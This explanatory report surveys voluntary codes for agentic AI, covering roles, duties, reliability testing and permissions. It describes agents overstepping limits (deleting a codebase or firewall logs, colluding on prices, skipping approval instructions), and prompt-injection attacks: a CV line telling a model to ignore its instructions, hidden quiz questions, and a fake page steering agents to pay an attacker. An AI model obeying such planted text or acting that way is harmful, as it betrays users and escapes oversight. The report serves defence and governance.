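# Voluntary codes of practice for agentic AI: what developers, deployers and users can do, and where standards or law are needed

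## Agentic AI, the people responsible for it and the kinds of voluntary code

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues complex goals by taking actions over many steps with limited direct supervision. While a chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent can send an email, update a customer database or make a payment itself, so its mistakes can affect people who never chose to use it. Companies and governments have responded in part with voluntary codes, written sets of practices that no law requires anyone to follow. A company following such a code might test an agent before releasing it, or require human approval before the agent spends money.

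By December 2026 OpenAI offered its personal agents, called dots, on its Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how agents already write code, answer customers and run routine office processes in workplaces.

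### What makes a system agentic

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with four components.

Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can manage. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has greater goal complexity than a classifier that only sorts the same questions into two groups. Environmental complexity depends on how many fields, people and outside tools are involved in the settings where the system can succeed, and on how long the work runs. A system that is expert at every board game ranks above one that is expert only at chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service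 representative is more adaptable than an automated service that follows fixed rules. The fourth component, independent execution, is how far the system can reliably reach its goals without a human stepping in. A car that drives itself in certain conditions has more independence than a car that needs a driver throughout.

A system can be high on one component and low on another. IBM's Deep Blue, which Shavit and colleagues count among the earlier agentic systems, defeated the world chess champion but could do nothing except play chess. Nor does a high degree of agenticness imply that a system is conscious or acts like a human. Because agenticness is a matter of degree, codes are harder to draft: duties need a threshold, and the definition does not set one. The drafter has to choose it, usually by looking at what a particular system can do and how closely anyone watches it.

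### An agent at work

OpenAI's announcement of December 2026 gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks earlier. The user's dot finds that the same set now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

The model, in this case GPT-6 Astra, reads, plans and picks the next step. A model by itself only produces text, which tools turn into actions. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and a user can connect more than 4,000 apps to it, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). The television task would need at least a way to find the receipt (such as a connected email account), a browser to look up the price and the policy, and a way to send the request to the store.

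Memory carries information from one session to the next, which the dot needs to connect today's price with a purchase made weeks ago. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with what ChatGPT has already stored about the user, then learns how that person likes to work.

Permissions determine which of the available tools an agent may use, and for what. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), the technology writer John Voorhees recounts setting up a dot in the week of its launch. At first it could access only its own computer, and it asked for each further tool when a task required it. Users can also write their own rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. In the television task, the refund request stops at an approval gate, a point where an agent must wait for a human decision before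 acting.

An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. IMDA distinguishes this from autonomy, which is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach the goal and depends on its instructions and on how often a human steps in. A programming agent that can search and read any file without asking, but cannot change one, has a small action space and a fair amount of autonomy. If the same agent can also use the web and edit files, but needs approval at every step, it has a large action space and little autonomy.

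### The parties

The model developer trains the AI model that an agent runs on. The system deployer builds and operates the agent around a model, including its tools, permissions and interface. The user is the person or organisation that starts a particular agent and gives it its goal. In the television example, OpenAI is both model developer and system deployer, and the subscriber is the user. The store is a third party, meaning anyone an agent deals with or affects who is not its developer, deployer or user. The compute provider runs the chips and data centres that the agent needs. It rarely knows much about the task, but it can cut off an agent that the user cannot or will not stop.

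Several companies often share a role. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model and ran the infrastructure connecting it to tools. A second company added the interface and the standing instructions, and a customer told the assistant what to schedule. OpenAI and the second company are both system deployers in this example. If the second company had also trained the model further on its own data, it might have become a model developer too.

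An employer can become a deployer without noticing. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators at a business that buys its shared agents control which apps an agent can access. By default, the agent must ask before it changes anything, but the person who builds it, often another of the customer's employees, can change that setting. A firm that relaxes the setting has made a design decision about the agent, regardless of how the contract describes the firm's role.

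The names for these roles also differ between codes. In IMDA's framework, the "deployer" is the organisation that puts an agent to use, and the "system provider" is the company that builds it. Anyone comparing two codes needs to check who each term covers before concluding that the codes disagree.

### How agents cause harm

Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, abuses and vulnerabilities. In a failure, the agent misses its objective, or reaches it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way, though nobody intended harm. Their example is a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. In an abuse, someone uses an agent for a harmful purpose, such as running a scam, and the agent may work exactly as its user wishes. A vulnerability lets an attacker take over or undermine an agent that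 is working for somebody else.

Prompt injection exploits a vulnerability of this kind. The attacker places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and only predicts what text should come next. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and material to examine.

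Databases once had a weakness that looks similar, SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a field meant for data. Programmers learned to send the commands and the data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed so completely. Filters and training can make an attack less likely to work, but designers should assume that some attacks will succeed. At worst, a successful attacker can use every tool the agent has, so designers should restrict what the model can do if it is tricked.

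*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports a harmless demonstration using a school quiz. The page showed five algebra questions, and the file contained a sixth that software could read but a person could not. The assistants Claude and Codex both recognised that something about the document was odd, but solved the sixth problem anyway.

Criminals use the same route. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page for programmers, found by the security company Zscaler, with instructions for agents in parts of the page that people never see. The page instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error, by sending money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on four of them.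 This was one scam in a sandbox, so the proportion is weak evidence about other attacks. It is still worrying, because a page on the open web remains available to any susceptible agent that visits it. Attackers also use email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

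All of these can cause direct harm, meaning harm traceable to what one agent did. Another example, from IMDA, is an agent that deletes a production codebase, the code a live service depends on. An investigator can in principle find the agent, the command and the company that granted the permission.

Indirect harm results from the use of many agents together and from society's reaction to that use. For example, competing shops might each let an agent set their prices. The agents could track one another's prices and settle on higher ones, though nobody told them to collude. Customers would pay more, but no single price change would look like a malfunction. IMDA notes that researchers have studied this behaviour in older pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents that run on language models.

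Systemic harm is indirect harm that spreads through connected systems or affects many organisations at once. Shavit and colleagues note that similarly trained systems tend to share weaknesses, and they imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbots all fail together. If many banks ran such agents on one model, a single fault could halt lending at all of them at the same time.

The difference between direct and indirect harm matters a great deal to anyone writing a code. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. In the examples of the shops and the banks, the harm may not result from anyone's carelessness. They therefore expect good practice by individual developers, deployers and users to address indirect harm only partly.

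### Kinds of instrument

The same practice, such as asking a human before an agent spends money, can appear in documents of very different force.

A company's own policy is the least binding kind of voluntary code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets capability levels at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The policy therefore required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged for itself whether Astra had crossed it, and can revise the policy.

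In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise in public, as seven American AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. A signatory that backs out has more to explain but still faces no penalty. Government guidance, such as IMDA's framework, adds the standing of a public body. The framework recommends practices for organisations that want to use agents, and IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies.

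A technical standard is an agreed specification detailed enough for companies to build products to it and test them against it. For example, TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. David C uses it to organise advice on prompt injection. Standards are normally optional, but they give buyers and auditors something definite to check.

A co-regulatory code is a voluntary code that serves as one accepted way of meeting a legal duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who decline the code must still meet the legal duty, because a law binds everyone within its scope.

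The ranking is only rough, because documents low on it can acquire legal effect, most simply through a contract. IMDA advises organisations to cover security, performance and data protection in their agreements with suppliers, and a supplier that signs such terms is legally bound by them.

Public promises can also count as advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", and *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, analyses early OpenAI claims that used the same words. In many countries consumer law forbids misleading claims about a product, so a company that advertises a safeguard may be breaking the law if the product lacks it.

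A court deciding whether someone was negligent asks what a reasonable and prudent party would have done. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agreed baseline practices, the precautions that people expect of every prudent party in a given role, could provide a basis for the answer. A deployer that never signed a code might then have to explain why it didn't take a precaution that its competitors routinely take.

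## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and users

Anyone who writes a code of practice must first decide who has to do what. This is hard with agents because several parties can usually prevent the same harm, and each has some reason to leave the job to another.

### The plane ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of dividing duties with an agent that buys a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake supplies. The model developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following what users want. The system deployer could have stopped the agent from buying anything without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let it spend money, if it were common knowledge that such agents make mistakes. Even the airline, a third party, could have required a human to confirm the booking.

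Each of these precautions also gives somebody else an excuse. The developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose model and the deployer connected it to a means of payment. The deployer can say that the model misread a simple request and that the user chose to switch purchasing on. The user can say that the deployer advertised an agent that shops, and the airline can say that it received a valid order. All of these claims can be true at once. In the worst case, the party blamed is one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Shavit and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it.

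Some precautions demand less and protect more people than others. An approval gate on purchases takes the deployer some engineering and each user a few seconds, and it protects everyone who uses the product. A user who never delegates a purchase loses much of the agent's usefulness. An airline that insisted on human confirmation would protect only its own customers, so every other seller would have to do the same. The developer can make such errors rarer, but Shavit and colleagues note that no developer can guarantee how a model will behave once others build on it. For these reasons, the main duty in the cheesecake case seems to belong to the deployer.

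The division of responsibility would not be the same for every agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest that when a hospital doctor uses an agent to make medical diagnoses, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic app, more may fall on the company.

### The argument for baseline practices

Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on what each party should do before an accident happens. Their argument has four steps:

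1. The point of holding people accountable for harm from agents is to give them a reason to make harm rarer and less severe, as efficiently as possible.
2. At least one person or legal entity, and not just an AI system, must therefore be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.
3. Several parties could often have prevented the same harm, so each can blame the others.
4. Society therefore needs agreed baseline practices for each role. After an accident, an investigator can compare each party's conduct with the baseline and find whose lapse let the harm through.

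The claim covers only uncompensated harm. If the deployer refunds the ticket, the user has lost nothing and nobody needs to establish fault. In the final step, a lapse matters only if it contributed to the harm. A deployer that kept no records of the agent's actions fell short of good practice, but that lapse did not cause the agent to buy the ticket.

The argument requires that somebody be accountable, but a comparison with the baseline would single out nobody if the developer, the deployer and the user all took every agreed precaution and the agent still did something none of them foresaw. A code would need a further rule for such accidents, for example that the deployer refunds mistaken purchases regardless of fault. Shavit and colleagues mention more radical proposals from other scholars, including legal personhood for agents combined with compulsory insurance, but make no strong recommendation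 about how to structure accountability.

The opposite case, in which two or three parties all fell short, is more common in practice. Several parties are then at fault under the baseline, but it has no rule for dividing the compensation among them. Companies can agree on part of the split in advance by contract, but an injured third party will not have signed that contract.

### Seven practices and who can carry them out

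Shavit and colleagues offer seven practices that could be used to build a baseline. Two of them depend on action logs and agent identifiers. An action log records what an agent did, when, with which permissions and for whom. An agent identifier is a checkable label that links a running agent to a responsible person or organisation. The table shows what each party could contribute, based on their discussion.

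| Practice | Model developer | System deployer | User | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | Tests the model for dangerous capabilities | Tests the agent on its intended task, and for possible misuse | Checks that the agent suits the job at hand | – |
| Constraining the action space and requiring approval | Trains limits into the model | Builds in limits and approval gates | Sets further limits; approves or refuses actions | – |
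| Setting default behaviours | Trains the model to prefer cautious, less disruptive actions | Makes the agent ask when the goal is unclear | States preferences and overrides defaults where needed | – |
| Making the agent's activity legible | Makes the model's reasoning easier to follow | Shows the user the action log and the agent's reasoning | Looks for mistakes and steps in | – |
| Automatic monitoring | – | Runs a second AI system that checks the agent | Can set up a separate monitor | – |
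| Attributability | – | – | Is traceable through the agent identifier | Third parties ask for the identifier before high-stakes dealings |
| Interruptibility and maintaining control | Trains the model to accept being shut down | Provides a way to stop the agent safely | Stops the agent | The compute provider can cut the agent off |

Shavit and colleagues do not prescribe their division of roles, and parts of it are uncertain. They suggest that the model developer might run checks that are useful everywhere, such as whether a model acts in line with its user's goals, but they leave open where those checks end and the deployer's tests begin. They also ask who should instil good default behaviour in a model whose developer never intended it for use in an agent. They do not settle who would issue or check the identifiers needed for attributability.

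The duties of developers, deployers and users depend on one another. A user cannot refuse a purchase if the deployer has not built an approval gate, or spot a mistake in a log if the deployer does not show it. A code that expects users to approve and review actions therefore has to first require deployers to build approval gates and show users the logs.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that none of their seven practices covers the security measures that would keep an attacker from hijacking an agent, although they expected hijacking to be a serious problem. Governments have since taken up the subject.

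### Three later codes

Of the three documents compared here, Singapore's IMDA framework (version 1.5, May 2026) divides duties in the most detail. It addresses both organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

Much of the division happens inside a single organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and run trial attacks to look for weaknesses. Staff who use the agents attend training, follow the organisation's policies and report faults.

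PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides responsibility for a system of three coordinated agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system suits its purpose, and a technology risk team advises on access rights and other controls. The firm's AI Factory builds and maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying model, so that end users do not have to deal with them. Users must check that a draft is accurate and complete before using it. The case study gives no error figures from before or after this arrangement, so it cannot show that clear roles improved the reports.

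IMDA also says that an organisation should ask suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, and should look for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool use. If a supplier does not offer these features, the organisation should find an alternative or narrow the task, perhaps by keeping the agent away from sensitive data. This works best for a customer with some bargaining power. The framework is not written for model developers, who appear mostly as suppliers to be questioned. IMDA describes risks that arise between organisations, such as pricing agents that collude, but its measures are for one organisation at a time.

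NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) deals only with security. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote it with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security centres and two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, and published it on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, so it reaches further up the supply chain than Singapore's framework. It covers attacks on agents, weaknesses inside them and risks from their own behaviour, including risks that enter through components and connections to other systems. This partly fills the gap that Shavit and colleagues left. Drafters will probably need another source for rules on refunds or on compensating third parties. For a method of mapping how untrusted data can move through a system of agents,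 IMDA refers readers to a draft from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct differs from both because it sets out how a model should behave. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code takes priority over the policies of "Operators", which in turn take priority over users' preferences. Operators are the people and organisations that build products on Microsoft's MAI models, which makes them system deployers in the terms used here. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, they take on responsibility for the appropriate use of the models they deploy.

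Several of the rules are specific enough to test. A model must not resist interruption or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. Unsupervised work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it without new authorisation. If a model could complete its task only by violating the code in a meaningful way, it should fail at the task. Hennis concludes that an agent that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and that deployers' staff who answer customers' complaints should know this.

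Hennis reports that the code's glossary limits its scope to Microsoft's MAI family and excludes other models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A company that runs an agent on another developer's model in Microsoft's cloud therefore cannot rely on the code. The site that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) lists MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a model built into GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The code applies to that model but not to the rest of Copilot, so a customer has to ask which model each feature uses.

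The draft also does not describe how Microsoft's models behave now. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft in September, and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The draft leaves legal and contractual obligations unchanged. Hennis advises buyers to treat it as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, which they can compare with what a model does, and not as a safeguard in itself.

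A bank that built an agent on an MAI model could use all three documents without much conflict, because one covers the bank's internal organisation, another its security and the third the model's conduct. None is mainly for a private person who runs an agent at home.

### An agent run at home

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for a personal assistant that takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can compile research, answer customers or debug code. Someone who installs it on a home computer, connects it to a model and gives it tasks is both the system deployer and the user.

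When the same person deploys and uses an agent, a layer of protection is lost. Usually a deployer's approval gate can catch a user's careless instruction, and a user may notice a flaw in the deployer's design. Here one person can make both mistakes, and nobody else is there to catch them. If the model also runs on that person's home computer, they are the compute provider as well. If the agent uses a company's model over the internet, the company can at least stop serving the model.

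IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw in May 2026, drawing on the experience of Singaporean government agencies and of companies including Grab and Microsoft. OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, and its default settings are permissive. The dangers include weak checks on who can give the agent orders, add-on "skills" written by strangers, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants information that the agent later relies on. IMDA advises organisations to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, to give it its own accounts and credentials, and to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also advises them to test the restrictions before relying on them, by checking whether the agent can carry out forbidden actions.

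A careful amateur could follow some of this advice, such as opening a separate email account for the agent or testing its limits by asking it to do something it should not be able to do. Other parts need expertise. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system's own controls where possible, because an agent can stop following a written instruction to ask first, and an attacker can get around it. Many home users would not know whether they had set up a system control or only a written instruction. The case study also assumes an employer who can train staff and monitor the agent.

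The usual three roles leave out the people who publish agent software. They build much of the agent but do not operate it, so they are not quite system deployers, and they may not have trained any model. However, they choose the default settings. A code could recommend that they release the software with approval gates and logging turned on and access to its chat channels restricted.

Open-source publishers, who may be volunteers, can choose safe defaults before release, even though they cannot supervise every copy and anyone can change the settings. A person who switches a safeguard off has made a deployer's decision, and it is fairer to impose a deployer's duties on that person than on someone who installed the software unchanged.

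### A fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model can become a model developer too, but Shavit and colleagues leave open how it and the original developer should divide the duties.

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a model on its purchasing records so that the agent places routine orders without interrupting staff. The model might also learn to skip necessary questions, such as the one that would have prevented the trip to Japan. The original developer's test results describe the model before this change. The developer may never have seen the retailer's data, and the retailer may know little about the original training. Shavit and colleagues say the science of predicting behaviour from training choices is in its infancy, so neither company can work out what the changed model will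 do unless somebody tests it.

The retailer is better placed to run those tests, since it knows what it changed and what the agent will be doing. But it should not have to invent them all. The developer could publish tests that customers can repeat, and warn them which safeguards are likely to weaken under further training. It is reasonable to expect more of the developer when the fine-tuning takes place on its own service, because it can test the result before releasing it. The developer cannot do this if the retailer downloads the model and trains it privately.

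The same difficulty affects any code that covers a family of models, as Microsoft's does. Drafters of such a code need to state how much additional training takes a model outside the family. Otherwise, a company could keep citing the original promises after changing the behaviour they describe.

### Agents from several vendors

Large organisations buy software from many suppliers, and much of it now includes agents. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, found that each supplier may have tested its agent within its own product, but actions that cross between products may have been tested much less. IMDA reports that MSD therefore confines each agent to its own supplier's products by default. The company loses some useful automation, but this reduces the number of untested combinations and leaves fewer parties to investigate when something goes wrong.

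Some people will want to keep the connections. Imagine that the cheesecake user's assistant passes the request to another company's shopping agent, which decides that authentic ingredients are available only in Japan and passes the request to a third company's travel agent. The travel agent books the flight as requested. Each vendor might show that its own agent met the baseline, because the error grew as the request passed along the chain. IMDA describes a similar failure, in which agents working on one task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals.

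An organisation that connected the agents is the natural party to test the whole chain, because it may be the only one that knows which agents are in it. It needs the vendors' cooperation to run these tests. IMDA's list of features to request from suppliers is useful for this, especially logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. Without those two features, an investigator could not tell where the request changed.

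The receiving agent can also help. Under Microsoft's draft code, as Hennis describes it, web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. A travel agent built on this principle would not treat the shopping agent's message as permission to spend the user's money. The permission would have to come from someone entitled to give it, so the deployers must agree on how agents pass permission along the chain.

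Stopping the chain is even harder. Shavit and colleagues propose that a user who can shut down an agent should also be able to shut down every further agent it starts. The first deployer cannot provide this alone when those agents belong to other companies. Sometimes no organisation has chosen the combination of agents, because one agent found the next by itself. A code could then place the duty on the deployer whose agent handed over the work, since that deployer decided to let its agent delegate to unknown agents.

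### How much to ask of users

Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, who knows more about it. A homeowner, for example, can rarely judge whether a builder has wired a wall properly. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and penalise bad work. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this theory to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) and argues that these remedies may work poorly on AI agents, which act at great speed and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

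The companies behind an agent do respond to incentives, and they know things the user does not, such as how often the agent failed in tests and at what. This affects what a code can ask. In the cheesecake case, the user's precaution was to refuse to delegate purchases to a system commonly known to be unreliable. A user cannot meaningfully take that precaution if only the deployer has seen the failure rate.

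Users therefore have to be informed before they are given duties. At a minimum, IMDA says, users should know what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not meet this standard or help users decide whether to trust an agent to buy groceries but not flights. A deployer could instead say which kinds of purchase it has tested and which it advises users to approve one by one.

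Users also know things that developers and deployers do not, such as their budget, an allergy in the family or that they have no plan to visit Japan. It is fair to ask them for a reasonably clear goal and any limit that matters a great deal to them, because only they can supply these. Users also know their own intentions, so someone who sets an agent to run a scam cannot use not knowing how the model works as an excuse.

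Business users can take on more duties than private ones. A company can negotiate for logs, train its staff and withhold sensitive data from a supplier that gives unsatisfactory answers. A private subscriber usually has to accept the standard terms or go without. If a code gives all users the same duties, they will be too light for companies or too demanding for private subscribers. Realistic duties for private users would be to use the available limits, read approval requests for large or irreversible actions, stop an agent that is misbehaving and report what happened.

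If users bear almost none of the loss from mistakes, some may become careless. A subscriber who is certain of a refund has little reason to read an approval request. A code can discourage this by making users bear part of the loss if they ignored a specific warning or deliberately turned off a safeguard. Shavit and colleagues leave open when using an agent outside its intended conditions makes the user responsible, and deployers have an interest in setting that threshold low. A deployer could ship an agent with purchase approvals off, hide the setting deep in a menu and then blame the user for not finding it. To prevent that, the code should require approvals to be on by default and hold users responsible for turning them off only if they did so after a clear explanation.

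## Testing whether an agent suits a task and limiting what it may do

A deployer can tell users which jobs to trust to an agent only after testing it on those jobs. The tests also show which tools and data the agent needs, so that the deployer can withhold the rest. Advice from Shavit and colleagues, IMDA and NCSC-NZ fits into six steps:

1. Describe the task, including when the agent should stop or hand over to a person.
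2. Rate how serious each likely error would be and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Test each subtask separately.
4. Test the whole task in conditions close to real use.
5. Set the agent's permissions and other limits, and check that they hold.
6. Release the agent to a few users, then widen its use in stages.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent would read a customer's message, find the order, check the order against the refund policy, pay or refuse the refund, and write back.

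### Describing the task and rating the errors

A good task description lets a tester decide whether a run succeeded. "Handle refunds" is too vague. A shop has to say which orders qualify, what the agent should do if the customer gives no order number, and what it must leave alone, such as other customers' orders. Writing this down may show that the job doesn't need an agent. IMDA notes that ordinary software following fixed rules suits some tasks better, and NCSC-NZ suggests asking whether an organisation could drop a low-value process.

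IMDA rates risk by looking separately at how much harm an error would do and how likely the error is. The harm depends on what data the agent can see, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone could reverse the change. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it cannot take back an email to another company. In the shop, staff can correct a wrongly refused refund when the customer complains, but they may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Errors become more likely as the agent gets more freedom, takes more steps and is exposed to more outside material.

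Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, used such ratings to decide how much its own IT support agent could do. It scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

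Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. That is reasonable for honest mistakes. But if an attacker tricks the agent into resetting somebody else's password, a second reset will not undo whatever the attacker read in the meantime. Ratings should therefore cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

NCSC-NZ is stricter than IMDA and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA's case studies include a payroll agent and one that analyses private-banking customers' wealth, both under tight controls. If drafters of a code ban sensitive tasks, compliance will be easier to check, but the ban will exclude some agents whose limits make serious harm unlikely.

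### Small errors over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

- at 99% reliability per step, 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so the agent completes the task without error 60.5% of the time;
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.951, or 95.1% of the time.

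An agent's steps are often not independent. If the shop's agent picks the wrong order at the start, every later step may go wrong too. Steps can also share a cause of failure, such as an ambiguous instruction or a date format that the model misreads. Errors then cluster in certain runs, so for the same average error rate, more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts, and the bad runs contain more errors. An agent may also notice an error and repair it before it ruins the task. The formula is a useful warning, but a deployer has to measure how often the whole task succeeds.

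Testing each subtask helps to locate a fault. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that built an agent to troubleshoot cloud services and tested the agent's information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. They suggest starting with risky subtasks, such as payments, when there are too many to test them all.

Tests of the whole task should use realistic tools and data, and testers should look at the steps as well as the result. In trials Google ran with Singaporean government agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to submit everything it had received. A tester who checked only whether the form was complete could have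 missed the unnecessary details.

### What repeated runs show

An agent can succeed at a request on one run and fail at the same request on the next, because a language model's output varies. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that most tests of agents that operate a computer report only the success rate from a single run, which hides this variation.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or refunding part of an order. Each model tried each task 20 times, always starting from the same records, while another program played the customer. Automatic checks compared the final records with the correct outcome, and a run failed if any change was wrong, missing or extra.

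Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate on a single run, 66.5%, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. The gap was much wider for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded on 51.7% of single runs but all 20 times on just 10.9% of the tasks. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, so with enough attempts a vendor could record a successful demonstration on nearly nine tasks in ten, even though a buyer could rely on it for only about one in ten.

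If Claude had a 66.5% chance of success on every task and every run were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the formula for this calculation and notes that real results often depart from it. Claude's results probably do so mainly because it almost always succeeds at some tasks and often fails at others. A deployer can therefore use repeated testing to find the dependable tasks and restrict the agent to them.

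Many of the failed runs ended without an error message, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. The shop therefore has to check who received a refund and how much, even when no error appears. Real use may also be harder than these tests, since the simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their minds.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models on two benchmarks. Across 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. One of their twelve measures scores consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, which is reasonable because a deployer can plan around a task that the agent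 never manages.

They also reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail, to see whether the agent could cope. They left the severity of harm out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the shop runs 300 varied test requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure, so the shop would need about 3,000 such runs to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

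An error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests. Whether this is acceptable depends on the earlier ratings, because 100 delayed refunds are much less serious than 100 disclosures of a stranger's address.

The calculation is also valid only if the test requests are a fair sample of real ones. Running a single request 300 times would reveal little about how the agent handles others. A low failure rate with ordinary customers also does not show that the agent can resist an attacker, who will search for a message that works. A model update can make the old results out of date, so IMDA recommends a review after such changes. The shop should then repeat the same tests and compare the results task by task, because the average can improve even if the agent has started failing at one task.

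### Permissions and other limits

When testing cannot make failure unlikely enough, a deployer can limit the damage a failure causes. The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The refund agent needs to see the order in question, but not every customer's history. It needs read-only access to the refund policy.

NCSC-NZ illustrates the danger with an imaginary agent that installs security updates and can change files throughout a company's computers. An employee asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The employee has no authority over them, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. NCSC-NZ also wants systems to check permissions at each action, because those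 granted at start-up may no longer be appropriate.

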